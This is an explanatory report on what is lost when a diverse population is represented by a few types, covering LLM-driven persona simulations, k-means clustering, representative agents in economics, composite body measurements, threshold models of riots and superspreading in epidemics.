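# What is lost when a diverse population is reduced to a few representative types

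## What does it mean to let a few types stand in for a population?

Researchers who simulate a society, or who want to know what its members think, rarely represent every member individually. They use a small set of profiles that each stand in for many people, or a computer program that answers as one invented person after another. The practice is old in economics, and it has spread since language models made human-sounding answers easy to produce. It always loses some information about the population, and rare behaviour and minority views tend to be lost first.

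One example is a simulation of New York City during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024) built a synthetic city of 8.4 million residents whose ages, incomes and occupations followed census figures. For every simulated week, they needed to know who would go to work. Asking GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, about each resident every week was not practical, so they grouped residents with the same characteristics, wrote one profile for each group, and asked the model about each profile three times. It took 400 queries to give every resident a decision for the week, or one query for every 21,000 people. At three queries per profile, that would mean about 130 profiles for the whole city.

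Chopra and colleagues call such a profile, which stands for everyone in a group, an archetype. This report calls it a type. Residents of the same type did not all act alike, because the model's answers only set the odds. If the model answered yes two times out of three, each resident in the group had a two-in-three chance of going to work that week, and the program drew separately for each of them.

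The simulated city is an agent-based model, in which many individual agents follow rules and interact so that a researcher can watch collective patterns form. *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) divides such a model into agents, their environment, and the interactions that connect them. In New York the agents are the residents, the environment includes the epidemic and the labour market, and the interactions take place through households, workplaces and travel. At each step the program updates a resident's state based on their current state, anything their neighbours pass on, such as an infection, and conditions in the city. The epidemic curve results from contacts between residents and is not written into the program.

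Two statistical terms help describe what the types leave out. A distribution shows how common each value is in a population, such as how many New Yorkers met nobody last week, how many met ten people and how many met three hundred. The tail is the rare behaviour at the edges of the distribution, here the few who met hundreds. In a distribution of opinions, the tail is the views that only one or two people in a hundred hold.

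A third term, heterogeneity, means lasting differences between individuals, as distinct from random variation in one person's choices. The two are easy to confuse because they can produce the same totals. Suppose that 30 percent of a group stays at home in any given week. The same people may stay at home every week while the others always go out, or each person may have a 30 percent chance of staying at home each week. Over ten weeks, 70 percent of the group never stays at home in the first case, but only about 3 percent in the second. The New York residents vary in the second way, because decisions within a type differ only by chance.

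### Two kinds of reduction

Researchers can shrink a population by grouping real people and keeping one profile per group. Sometimes an algorithm finds the groups, which is called clustering. In the best-known method, k-means, the researcher picks the number of groups, k. The program places k provisional centres among the data, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its people, and repeats the last two steps until nobody changes group. Each final centre is an average, so it may not match any actual person. If half the households in a group have no children and half have two, the typical household has one child, though no household in the group does.

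Chopra and colleagues divided attributes such as age and income into bands and treated each combination of bands as a type, instead of using a clustering algorithm, but the effect is much the same. Both methods preserve the differences among the types' averages (the between-type variation) but lose the differences among people assigned to the same type (the within-type variation), unless the researcher restores them by some other means.

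The other kind of reduction happens when a single language model generates every simulated person. A language model is a program that, given some text, assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and writes by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. It learns these probabilities in pre-training, from a very large body of text by many writers. Developers then use post-training to turn this text predictor into an assistant, partly by rewarding the kinds of answers that human raters prefer.

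Researchers simulate different people with one model by giving it personas, which are descriptions of people for the model to answer as. The New York personas were short. Each listed gender, age, area and monthly income, followed by the number of local infections, the months since the pandemic began and any stimulus payment, and ended by requiring a yes or no. Other personas are more detailed. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes agents whose instructions give them roles, personalities, motives and memories in ordinary language.

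A language model can answer as a million different personas, but it uses the same learned probabilities for all of them. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that current models tend to act as an "average persona", which limits how well they can represent a society whose members behave differently. If so, a simulated population may have far fewer distinct characters than its list of names and occupations suggests.

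This second reduction is harder to notice because someone who generates people from a language model never picks a number of types, and may have no original records to compare them with. Someone who groups real people chooses the number of groups, and can check the original records to see how far members differ from their profile. The New York simulation involves both reductions, since the researchers first merged residents into types and then took every type's behaviour from GPT-3.5.

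### Why modellers accept the loss

The most obvious reason to let a few types stand in for a population is cost. In *Large Population Models*, Chopra (2025) reported that existing simulations used between 25 and 1,000 language-model agents, far fewer than a city's population, and proposed types as the way to combine elaborate behaviour with a full-sized population. But simulations are getting larger, and *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* cites several platforms, proposed in 2024 and 2025, that run thousands to millions of such agents. Cost is therefore a weaker reason for grouping people than it was. Paying for one query per person removes only the grouping, however, because a single model still generates everyone's behaviour.

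Privacy is another reason. Chopra and colleagues grouped incomes and demographic attributes into bands partly to protect the people behind the census data, and Chopra notes that regulations can block access to the most useful records altogether. Banding protects people by making them hard to tell apart, so some of the loss is intentional.

Often, too, the data on individuals do not exist. A census records age and income, but not how someone will react to the ninth month of an epidemic. It is then a little unfair to say that using a type discards information, since the researcher never had it, and inventing a detailed individual would only hide the fact that it is missing.

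Simple types also make a model's results easier to explain. Modellers have long kept their agents simple so that they could trace a collective result back to the rule that caused it. *Too Human to Model* (2025) argues for keeping this habit, because agents built on language models behave in such detail that the link between individual behaviour and the collective result becomes unclear. On this view, a crude type can be better than a lifelike one for understanding a mechanism. This is a good argument for simple agents but a weaker one for identical agents, because a model can have simple rules and still let individuals differ in how they apply them.

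### One agent for a whole economy

Economists took the idea further and reduced the population to a single representative. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth described a single dealer as a "representative particular" with a class of competitors behind him, and in 1890 Alfred Marshall introduced the representative firm. Marshall intended it only for drawing the supply curve of an industry whose firms differed. According to Hartley (1996), in *Retrospectives*, critics attacked it for ignoring important differences and drove it out of the discipline.

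In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so past relations between economic totals are a poor guide to what a new policy will do. Economists responded by building their models from individual decisions. The easiest way to do that was to give the whole economy the preferences of one person, the representative agent, and so the idea came back into use.

Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, objected that a group's choices need not behave like those of any individual. Mathematical results from the 1970s had already shown that when the demands of many sensible shoppers are added up, only three properties are certain to carry over to the total. It changes smoothly with prices, respects the overall budget, and depends only on relative prices. The group may therefore choose x when it could have had y, and on another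 occasion choose y when it could have had x, which no textbook consumer would do. Economists who model the group as a single consumer assume a consistency that the group may not have.

Kirman had three further objections that are more useful in practice to anyone working with types. One is that a representative who matches the group today may stop matching it once a policy affects some members and not others. Kirman's example is a limit on how much investors may borrow to buy shares. The limit constrains only some investors, so a representative fitted to the market before the rule gives misleading predictions about the market after it.

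A one-person model also makes tests ambiguous. If the data contradict it, the theory of behaviour may be wrong, or the mistake may be treating the population as one person. For example, economists were puzzled that American consumption was much steadier than a standard theory of saving seemed to allow. Kirman cites a model by Richard Clarida in which everyone obeys that theory and people differ only in age, and total consumption still comes out steady.

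A representative consumer can be a poor guide to a group's welfare. It can make exactly the choices that the group makes in total and still prefer situation A to situation B when every member prefers B. Kirman credits the first numerical example to the economist Michael Jerison. In *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, Jerison (2006) found that this reversal disappeared from the known examples when people's preferences changed slightly. He then built an example that withstands such changes, in which a price doubles and the real consumers need 56 percent more income than the representative would to compensate. It works only if the representative buys more of some good as its price rises, which is rare. Jerison concluded that the error is probably small in most macroeconomic uses.

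*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) gives a smaller example without unusual goods. Constantine and Patience share a household and decide by adding up their satisfaction. Each values a reward less the longer it takes to arrive. Constantine multiplies its value by 0.5 for every day of waiting, and Patience by 0.8. They can have 10 units of satisfaction each today or 15 each tomorrow.

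| Choice | Constantine | Patience | Household total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 today | 10 | 10 | **20** |
| 15 tomorrow | 7.5 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 10 tomorrow | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| 15 the day after | 3.75 | 9.6 | **13.35** |

Constantine always wants the earlier reward and Patience always wants the later one. Their household takes the earlier reward when it is available today, but switches to the later one when both are a day further off. This happens because Constantine's stake shrinks faster with delay, so Patience's preference counts for more the further off the rewards are.

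No single person with a fixed daily discount factor could make both choices, because the first requires a factor below two thirds and the second a factor above it. An "average" member with a factor of 0.65 would get today's decision right and all the later ones wrong. More generally, Jackson and Yariv proved that whenever people discount the future differently, any way of combining their preferences that respects unanimous wishes and does not simply obey one member must be inconsistent over time. Their later paper, *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* (2018), shows a similar problem with attitudes to risk. If each person's caution relative to the size of the reward is constant but differs between people, the group becomes less cautious as the reward grows.

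Using a hundred types in place of one agent weakens these objections somewhat, since each type represents fewer people. But each type still assigns a single profile to people who differ, and a policy can still affect them differently. Making the members of a group more alike isn't always enough to solve the problem. Kirman describes a result, obtained with K. Koch, that total demand can be as badly behaved as before even when all consumers have the same preferences and almost the same income. Diversity can sometimes make total demand smoother, because people who switch products at different prices don't produce the sudden jump that occurs when everyone switches at the same price. A model with too few types may therefore show jumps that a more varied real population would not.

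How much is lost by using a few types depends on the question being asked. Kirman thought that the representative agent "deserves a decent burial", but that verdict is too sweeping to extend to every use of types. Clement (2009) argued more mildly in *We Beg to Differ*, a note for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, that models that treat everyone as average are useful for some purposes but cannot show economists how gains and losses fall on different people. In the case of the simulated New York, a health official who wants to know roughly how many people will be at work next week may lose very little by using 130 profiles. But the profiles remove the differences the official would need to estimate how many residents will never stay at home, whatever the payment.

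## What information does grouping people into types discard?

Statisticians usually measure how varied a population is by its variance. They take each person's distance from the average, square it, and average the squares. When a researcher sorts people into types, the variance splits exactly into two parts. The between-type variation is the variance that would remain if every member had their type's average value. The within-type variation is the variance among the members of each type, averaged over the types, with larger types counting for more. In symbols, with Y for a person's value and T for their type:

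Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | T]) + E[Var(Y | T)]

Here Var is the variance, E is an average, and "| T" means "among people of the same type". This is the law of total variance. Replacing each person with the average of their type keeps the first term and sets the second to zero.

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare applies the law to the final grades of a class of 30 students in two sections. The first section has 10 students who average 90, and the second has 20 who average 60, so the class averages 70. The variance between the sections is 200. The variance within them is 10 in the first and 20 in the second, or 16.7 on average when weighted by section size, so the total variance is 216.7. Replacing each student's grade with the section average would therefore keep 92 percent of the variation. If both sections had averaged 70, it would have kept none. The law doesn't guarantee that a grouping is informative,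 so researchers have to measure how much of the variation in people's opinions age or party explains.

### Why small, distant groups disappear

Suppose 100 people rate a proposal from 0 to 10. Forty-five give it a 2, 45 give it a 6, and 10 give it a 10. The average is 4.6, and the variance is (45 × 2.6² + 45 × 1.4² + 10 × 5.4²) / 100 = 6.84. A researcher then uses k-means to sort these people into two types. Because k-means groups neighbouring values, it can split them only between 2 and 6 or between 6 and 10.

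| Grouping | Type averages | Between-type variation | Within-type variation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 alone, 6 and 10 together | 2 and 6.7 | 5.53 | 1.31 | 81% |
| 2 and 6 together, 10 alone | 4 and 10 | 3.24 | 3.60 | 47% |

The first split is the best, keeping 81 percent of the variation, which most analysts would consider good for two numbers. But it leaves no one above 7, because it averages the ten people who fully supported the proposal into a lukewarm group. It also makes the 45 people at 6 look slightly keener than they are.

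This happens because k-means minimises the average squared distance between people and their centres. The total variance is fixed, so this is the same as maximising the variation between types. *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (He, 2024) gives this variation for two types as N₁ × N₂ × d², where N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the types and d is the distance between their averages. Giving the ten supporters their own type scores 90 × 10 × 6² = 32,400, while merging them with the people at 6 scores 45 × 55 × 4.73², or about 55,300. Merging reduces the distance between the types, but the product of their sizes is largest when they are equal, and in this case the larger product outweighs the shorter distance. Researchers call this tendency towards types of similar size the uniform effect.

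A small group gets its own type if it is far enough from the others. With the other two camps at 2 and 6, the ten supporters would have to be above 12.6, which is off the scale. If they stayed at 10, there would have to be more than 45 of them. A handful of billionaires can be far enough from everyone else to form a type in wealth data, but a small minority in a survey often cannot, because the scale limits how far their answers can be from everyone else's.

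Adding a third type solves the problem in this example because there are only three opinions to represent. With more opinions, the extra type may not go to the smallest group. Suppose that 22 people hold 1, 22 hold 3, 54 hold 6 and 2 hold 10. With three types, k-means separates the people at 1 from those at 3 and groups the two people at 10 with those at 6. Separating the 44 people at 1 and 3, who are only two points apart, reduces the total error more than separating two people who are four points from their nearest neighbours. Those two get their own type only when a fourth is added. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) shows the same problem in three groups of very uneven size. K-means failed to recover the groups with three types, but with six it found the smaller groups and split the large one into four. The paper therefore recommends starting with too many types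 and then merging some of them.

Some software also deletes small types. *Small Is Not Dead* (Weiss, 2026) examined e-means, a fast version of k-means in the FAISS software library. At regular intervals, the program removes any cluster with less than a tenth of the average number of members and uses its centre to split a large cluster. This usually helps, because most small clusters in the data it was designed for are redundant. Weiss tested it on 20 groups of 2,000 points and three distant groups of 80, starting with a centre on each distant group. After five passes, all three distant groups had lost their centres in all ten runs. When Weiss changed the rule to remove small clusters only if they were also close to another centre, all three distant groups kept their centres in every run.

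Deleting the centres of small groups can even increase the error that the method is meant to reduce. In a set of forest records with a few very rare soil types, Weiss found that the error after two passes was 58 percent above that of ordinary k-means with the size rule on, and 24 percent below it with the rule off. Losing the rare points' centres added so much error because those points were far from the rest.

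Grouping people into types loses the tail mainly when there are few types. *Distributional Clustering* (Krishna, Mak and Joseph, 2019) used k-means to find 100 centres for 100,000 values drawn from a bell curve, and the centres were more spread out than the data. In one dimension, as the number of centres grows, their density approaches the cube root of the data's density, rescaled. For a bell curve, this is another bell curve about 1.7 times as wide. Counting each centre equally would therefore exaggerate the tail, but weighting each centre by its number of members corrects this. In practice, people tend to use few types. Nielsen and Jansen, who studied profiles of online audiences, observe that most such studies produce fewer than ten, however varied the users are.

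Methods that give extra weight to points in small clusters also give extra weight to outliers. Ten people who answered 10 may be a real minority, or they may have misread the question, and the grouping algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases.

### What the averages get wrong

Predicting people's responses from their type's average opinion gives the right total only when responses rise in a straight line with opinion. If everyone donates ten dollars per point of opinion, the 100 people in the first example give $4,600, and so do their two types. But if only people above 8 volunteer for the campaign, ten people volunteer and the model predicts none, because both types are below 8. If the threshold is 6.5 instead, the same ten people volunteer, but the model predicts 55 because the type at 6.7 is now above the threshold. The error can therefore go in either direction.

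For a smooth curve, the error is easier to predict. If the hours people give to the campaign equal the square of their opinion, the true average is 28 hours, while the average calculated from the two types is 26.7. The 1.3-hour difference is exactly the within-type variance in the table. For other smooth curves, the error is roughly the within-type variance times half the second derivative, which measures how sharply the curve bends. A grouping that keeps most of the variance may therefore be good enough for a gentle curve but useless for a threshold.

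*The "Average Man"?* (Daniels, 1952), a technical note for the US Air Force, gives the example of a doorway exactly as high as the average man. He can walk through it, but the taller half of the population has to stoop.

Grouping can also distort the relationship between two traits. Suppose two office workers and two nurses report how worried they are about an infection and how many days a week they go out to work.

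| Person | Worry | Days out |
|---|---|---|
| Office worker 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Office worker 2 | 3 | 2 |
| *Office average* | *2* | *3* |
| Nurse 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Nurse 2 | 5 | 4 |
| *Nurse average* | *4* | *5* |

In each occupation, the more worried person goes out less, and among all four people, worry and days out are uncorrelated. But the average nurse is more worried than the average office worker and also goes out more, so in a model built from the two averages, worry and days out have a perfect positive correlation. Someone who relied on that model might conclude that frightening people makes them go out more. The covariance of two traits, which measures how they vary together, splits into a between-type and a within-type part, just as the variance does. Grouping discards the within-type part, which is negative in this example, and keeps the between-type part, which is positive.

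People who belong to several small groups at once are especially hard to represent because most methods assign each person to one type. For example, a city may provide spoken translation for the typical immigrant, who can hear, and local sign-language interpreters for the typical deaf resident, who knows the local sign language. Neither service helps the city communicate with a deaf immigrant who uses a foreign sign language, so even combining the needs of the two groups misses what this person needs.

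Giving every combination of traits its own type quickly becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no traits have 1,024 combinations, and the roughly 130 profiles in the New York simulation could cover every combination of only seven. A combination without its own type can still describe many people. If three independent traits each occur in a tenth of the population, one person in a thousand has all three. That is 8,400 residents in a city of 8.4 million, but only about one respondent in a survey of a thousand.

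### How few people match a whole profile

The same multiplication means that a profile made of several averages may describe nobody. Daniels tested this with the body measurements of 4,063 Air Force flying personnel. The study is often retold as one about cockpits, but Daniels chose ten measurements that were useful for designing clothes. A man counted as approximately average on a measurement if he fell within 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, a band that held roughly the middle 25 to 30 percent on most measurements. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.)

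Daniels checked the 4,063 men against one measurement at a time. Of these men, 1,055 were of about average height, and 302 of those also had an average chest. Adding sleeve length left 143, and the next six measurements reduced the number to 73, 28, 12, 6, 3 and finally 2. Neither of those two men was about average on the tenth measurement.

The sizes of Daniels's bands imply that about one man in 350,000 would have passed all ten measurements if they had been unrelated. But body measurements are related, since tall men tend to have long arms, so men were eliminated more slowly. Two men remained after nine measurements, compared with an expected 0.05 if the measurements had been unrelated, but neither was average on the tenth.

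Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design*, repeated the test on newer data with a slightly wider band. Three of the 6,068 people in a military sample met all ten criteria, and none of the 2,391 in a civilian sample did. About a third of the military sample were women, but all three people who met the criteria were men, and no woman met all of the first six. The combined average for men and women described women, the smaller group, less well.

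The result depends partly on how strictly one defines average. But even if two thirds of people counted as average on each measurement, only about 2 percent would count as average on every one of ten unrelated measurements.

Product designers face the same difficulty with their own kind of persona, a description of an invented customer meant to represent a group of real ones. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Personas as Information*, Chapman, Love and colleagues (2008) treated such a description as a list of attributes and counted how many real people matched the whole list. They generated 10,000 random descriptions for each of six market-research surveys, which had between 268 and 10,307 respondents, choosing common answers more often than rare ones. By their formula, a description with five attributes, each with two to four possible values, should fit about one person in 200. In five of the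 six surveys, at least 99 percent of the descriptions with nine or more attributes matched nobody.

Random descriptions are an unfair stand-in for carefully researched ones. Chapman and colleagues accept that a designer might do better, and argue only that the designer should check. A more basic objection is that a type need not match its members in everything. A profile with the wrong sleeve length can still predict votes if sleeve length has no bearing on how people vote. The evidence against composite profiles is therefore strongest when the outcome depends on many traits together, as the fit of a uniform does. It is also a reason to limit detail, because each fact a writer adds to make a profile more lifelike reduces the number of people it describes.

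### Types where there are no groups

Types with names are easy to mistake for natural kinds, meaning divisions that exist in the population whether or not anyone looks for them. Clustering is poor evidence for such divisions because k-means returns as many types as the researcher requests. Suppose a population's ages are spread evenly from 20 to 80. If the researcher requests two types, k-means produces a "young" type centered on 35 and an "old" type centered on 65, with the border at 50. People aged 49 and 51 end up in different types, although they are much closer in age to each other than to most members of their own types. The two types still keep 75 percent of the variance in age, so a high share does not show that the groups are real.

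Finding the same types repeatedly doesn't prove that a population contains separate groups. In *Archetypal Analysis*, Cutler and Breiman (1994) generated 1,000 points from a single two-dimensional bell curve, removed the outermost ones, and fitted four types using their own method. In 100 repetitions with new points, the four types appeared in about the same places, at the ends of the long and short axes of the cloud of points. They reflected the shape of the cloud, which had no separate groups.

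Some populations do seem to fall into groups, though not always the ones a modeller would expect. In *Characterizing Location Preferences in an Exurban Population*, Fernandez, Brown and colleagues (2005) studied why residents of the outer Detroit area had chosen their homes. They reported distinct groups whose members had similar preferences, but simple social and demographic characteristics did not predict well which group a resident belonged to. A modeller who sorted these residents by age and income, as Chopra and colleagues sorted New Yorkers, would have missed much of the difference in what they wanted.

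### Keeping the extremes or the spread

Cutler and Breiman's method partly addresses the loss of the tail by choosing extremes instead of typical cases. It grew out of a problem much like that of simulating a city. The US Environmental Protection Agency had funded computer models of ozone in the lower atmosphere that took 24 hours to simulate 24 hours, so researchers could simulate only a few days and had to choose which. Cutler and Breiman call the extremes archetypes, but Chopra and colleagues use the same word for types.

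Archetypal analysis approximates each person as a mixture of a few extreme profiles, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. Each profile is itself a mixture of real people, so the method can't produce impossible ones. It chooses profiles z₁ to z_p and weights α that bring α_i1 z₁ + … + α_ip z_p as close as possible to each person x_i. A computer alternates between finding the best weights for the current profiles and the best profiles for the current weights. If there is only one profile, it is the average, but when there are several, the best ones lie on the outer edge of the data.

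Two extremes, at 2 and 10, describe the 100 people who rated the proposal without any loss, because each person at 6 is an equal mix of the two. K-means needed three types to do as well. Real data with many traits don't reduce so neatly, but Cutler and Breiman found that three extreme days, one of them a hot summer day with high ozone, could represent most of nine weather and pollution variables over 330 days in Los Angeles surprisingly well. They also described the heads of 200 Swiss soldiers, measured for the design of face masks, as mixtures of a few extreme heads. Extremes are useful to a mask designer because a mask that fits only the typical head is of little use to soldiers whose heads are far from typical.

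Extremes don't solve the problem of nonlinear responses, however. Suppose a modeller simulates only the people at 2 and 10, then estimates everyone else's behaviour as a weighted mix of theirs. If people volunteer only when their opinion is above 8, each person at 6 counts as half a volunteer, and the model predicts 32.5 volunteers instead of ten. The modeller could first reconstruct each person's opinion from the weights and then apply the rule, but that means simulating everyone, which using the extremes was meant to avoid.

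Archetypal analysis is also sensitive to errors, because a single outlier can pull an extreme towards it. *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the method's main limitations, along with the lack of a clear way to choose the number of extremes. The survey describes the method as complementary to clustering, which seems right, since clustering shows what is typical in a population and archetypal analysis shows how far the population extends.

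Recording the spread around each type, as well as its average, preserves some of the information that grouping discards. Statisticians do this with mixture models, which describe the population as several overlapping bell curves, each with its own centre, width and share of the people. K-means is a restricted version of such a model, in which every type has the same round spread and each person belongs entirely to one type. A researcher who reports only the k-means centres therefore leaves out the spread that the method assumes.

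A modeller can restore the amount of variation within a type without restoring the shape of its distribution. In the example, if the modeller draws the 55 members of the type at 6.7 from a bell curve with that type's standard deviation of 1.54, the total variance returns to 6.84 on average. But only about two people fall above 9.5, where there were ten, and about seven fall below 5, where this type had none. Drawing each trait separately also leaves out the correlations within a type, such as the one between worry and days out, so the model needs the covariances too.

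Fernandez and colleagues recommend simulating where people live with a few classes of agent, each with a distribution of preferences estimated from survey answers. Modellers can avoid assuming a bell curve by drawing actual members of a type at random and keeping each person's traits together. That would restore the ten supporters and the correlations among traits, but it requires individual records, which may be unavailable under privacy rules.

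## When do individual differences change the outcome of a simulation?

In the earlier example, the people rating a proposal did not influence one another, so grouping them distorted the totals only once. In an agent-based model, people respond to one another's actions. If a model built from types has the wrong number of people acting at the first step, that error carries over into later steps. Sometimes it fades, but it can also decide the outcome.

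In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied yes-or-no decisions that depend on how many others have already said yes, such as joining a strike, adopting birth control in a village or walking out of a boring lecture. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example is a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as more people take part, and people differ in how much safety they want before joining.

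Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else has a low enough threshold to follow. This change raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51. As Granovetter points out, newspapers would probably report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second.

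The general rule is short:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

Here r(t) is the number of people rioting at step t, and F(x) is the number of people whose threshold is x or less. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. In the original crowd, F(r) = r + 1 until everyone is rioting. One person will riot alone, two will riot once one has started, and so on. In the altered crowd, F(1) is still 1, so the riot stops at one person.

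### Five types and no riot

A modeller might simplify the original crowd into five types of 20 people, with average thresholds of 9.5, 29.5, 49.5, 69.5 and 89.5. Nobody in the simplified crowd starts, because the lowest threshold is now 9.5. This happens even though the grouping is excellent by the measure in the previous section, keeping 96 percent of the variance and leaving the overall average unchanged.

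| Crowd | Average threshold | Variance kept | Rioters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, thresholds 0 to 99 | 49.5 | 100% | 100 |
| Five types of 20 | 49.5 | 96% | 0 |
| 99 types, merging only the people at 50 and 51 | 49.5 | over 99.9% | 50 |

Using more types does not help much. Merging any two people with neighbouring thresholds into one type raises the threshold of the more willing person, and the riot stops at that point. The modeller needs 100 types for 100 people to reproduce the full riot in this crowd.

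That is an extreme case, because the riot needs every person to act in turn. Granovetter shows how fragile it is by imagining a large city with the same even range of thresholds, where crowds of 100 form at random. About 37 percent of these crowds contain nobody with threshold 0, so no riot starts. Another 14 percent have one such person but nobody with threshold 1, so only one person riots. The whole crowd riots in only about 3 percent of cases. Two cities with identical populations could therefore have very different histories of rioting by chance.

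For someone studying the city, this range of outcomes matters more than the result for one particular crowd. The five types also miss the range, because they produce no rioters every time. If the modeller instead draws each person's threshold at random from their type's range, such as 0 to 19 for the lowest type, about 49 percent of simulated crowds have one rioter or none, close to the 51 percent for random crowds. Restoring the variation within types therefore recovers the odds, but not the outcome of the original crowd.

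The outcome is also sensitive to the amount of variation when thresholds follow a bell curve. Granovetter considered 100 people whose thresholds average 25 and varied only the standard deviation. As it rises, the final number of rioters climbs slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. Suppose the true standard deviation is 12.5, but a modeller uses a bell curve with the right average and only 90 percent of the variance. The standard deviation in the model is then 11.9, so the model predicts no more than about six rioters instead of nearly 100.

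Grouping can also start a riot that would not have happened. Suppose ten people have a threshold of 0, four have a threshold of 1, seven have a threshold of 15, and the other 79 have thresholds of 21, 22 and so on up to 99. The riot stops at 14 people because the next seven need 15. If the modeller merges the four and the seven into one type with their average threshold of 9.9, the ten instigators are enough for all eleven to join. There are then 21 rioters, so the person with a threshold of 21 joins, followed by everyone else in turn.

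Granovetter criticised an earlier riot model that divided a crowd into militants and moderates, because he doubted that two categories could describe the variation in a real crowd. His own examples prove that two crowds with nearly the same average can behave very differently, but he invented the distributions and does not show how often real crowds are so close to a tipping point. The people in his basic model also see everyone else and know exactly how many have joined.

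### Filling a city in five ways

Brown and Robinson (2006), in *Effects of heterogeneity in residential preferences on an agent-based model of urban sprawl*, used a survey from south-eastern Michigan to simulate people choosing where to live. The simulated residents wanted to be near jobs and other services, in attractive surroundings, and among people like themselves. An earlier analysis of the survey had found seven groups, each made up of people with similar preferences. Brown and Robinson used the survey to set the residents' preferences in different ways, and also ran a version of the same model with random preferences.

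| Source of each resident's preferences | Variation among residents |
|---|---|
| Random draws | Variation with no basis in the survey |
| The mean of the whole survey | None |
| One distribution with the survey's mean and standard deviation | Overall spread, but no groups |
| The means of the seven groups | Between-type only |
| Seven distributions, one per group | Between-type and within-type |

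In the University of Waterloo's *SOME-REP*, a teaching version of the model, each newcomer looks at a random 15 of the landscape's 5,625 locations before choosing one. This limit represents the incomplete information of someone looking for a home. Sprawl is the number of developments more than 31 cells from the original service centre in the middle of the map. Residents care about who their neighbours are, so each arrival changes how attractive nearby locations are to the next person.

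Brown and Robinson ran each version repeatedly and found that adding heterogeneity significantly affected both sprawl and clustering. CoMSES Net's *Replication of an agent-based model using the Replication Standard* later rebuilt the model in different software and reproduced the original.

For anyone working with types, the most useful comparison is between the seven group means and the seven group distributions. Both versions have the same group averages, so any systematic difference in sprawl would come from variation within the groups. The overall finding that heterogeneity matters doesn't show how large that difference is. It is evidence against giving every resident the same preferences, but not enough to reject seven types in favour of seven distributions.

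The landscape was also hypothetical. In *SLUCE's Original Model for Experimentation (SOME)*, Robinson presents the model as a simple tool for generating and evaluating ideas about settlement, a more modest purpose than forecasting how a particular city will grow.

The differences a modeller needs to keep depend on the result of interest. In *Effects of agent heterogeneity in the presence of a land-market*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2013) varied residents' budgets and preferences separately in a simulated land market. Differences in budget strongly affected socioeconomic results, while differences in preference mattered more for the spatial pattern of development. The relationship became more complicated as they added more features of a real market. Sorting residents into types by income might therefore show reasonably well who can afford land, but not where the city spreads.

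### A few people who cause most of an outbreak

Early in an epidemic, a few highly infectious people can decide the outcome, even though nobody has a threshold. With some diseases, most infected people infect nobody, while a few infect dozens. A model that gives every case the average infectiousness leaves out both groups.

James Lloyd-Smith and colleagues proposed a model of this variation in 2005. Suppose each case infects three others on average, and nearly everyone is still susceptible. Let q be the probability that an outbreak starting from one case dies out by itself. If that case infects n people, the outbreak ends only if all n resulting chains of infection end, which has probability qⁿ. So q must equal the average of qⁿ over the possible values of n.

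If everyone is equally infectious, the number of people each case infects varies only by chance and follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent random events. This gives

q = e^(−R(1 − q))

where R is the average number of new cases per case. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues let individual infectiousness vary according to a gamma distribution, a flexible curve that can have a long tail. The result is

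q = (1 + (R/k)(1 − q))^(−k)

and in both equations the smallest solution between 0 and 1 is the answer. The dispersion parameter, k, measures how evenly infectiousness is spread. As *Superspreading events in the transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2* explains, a smaller k means a longer tail, and as k grows very large the model becomes the Poisson one again.

For SARS, the coronavirus disease that spread in 2003, the usual estimate of k is 0.16. The table compares this value with a less extreme one and with a population in which everyone is equally infectious. In all three scenarios, each case causes an average of three new cases.

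| | Equal infectiousness | k = 0.87 | k = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases who infect nobody | 5% | 27% | 62% |
| Cases who infect ten or more people | 0.1% | 6% | 10% |
| Outbreaks from one case that die out | 6% | 36% | 76% |

With k at 0.16, an outbreak that starts from a single case usually dies out, because the first few people infected are unlikely to include someone who infects many others. But the expected number of cases in each generation is the same in all three columns, so the outbreaks that survive must be larger. After several generations, a surviving outbreak has on average about four times as many cases with k at 0.16 as with equal infectiousness. A health official who relied on the average would expect almost every imported case to start an epidemic, and would underestimate how fast the actual epidemics grew.

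The difference in the odds matters mainly when there are few cases. If ten infected travellers arrive separately, the chance that all ten outbreaks die out is only about 7 percent, even with k at 0.16. Once hundreds of people are infected, chance alone is very unlikely to end the epidemic in any of the three versions.

The figure of 0.16 may exaggerate the variation. Researchers estimate k by tracing who infected whom, and tracing is rarely complete, so some people who appear to have infected nobody did infect others. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* recalculates k without any of the cases that have no recorded onward infections. The median k for SARS rises to 0.87, and the data for MERS, Ebola and influenza no longer show unusual variation. This method probably understates the variation, because many of the excluded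 cases really did infect nobody. Even at 0.87, an outbreak is six times as likely to die out as it would be if everyone were equally infectious.

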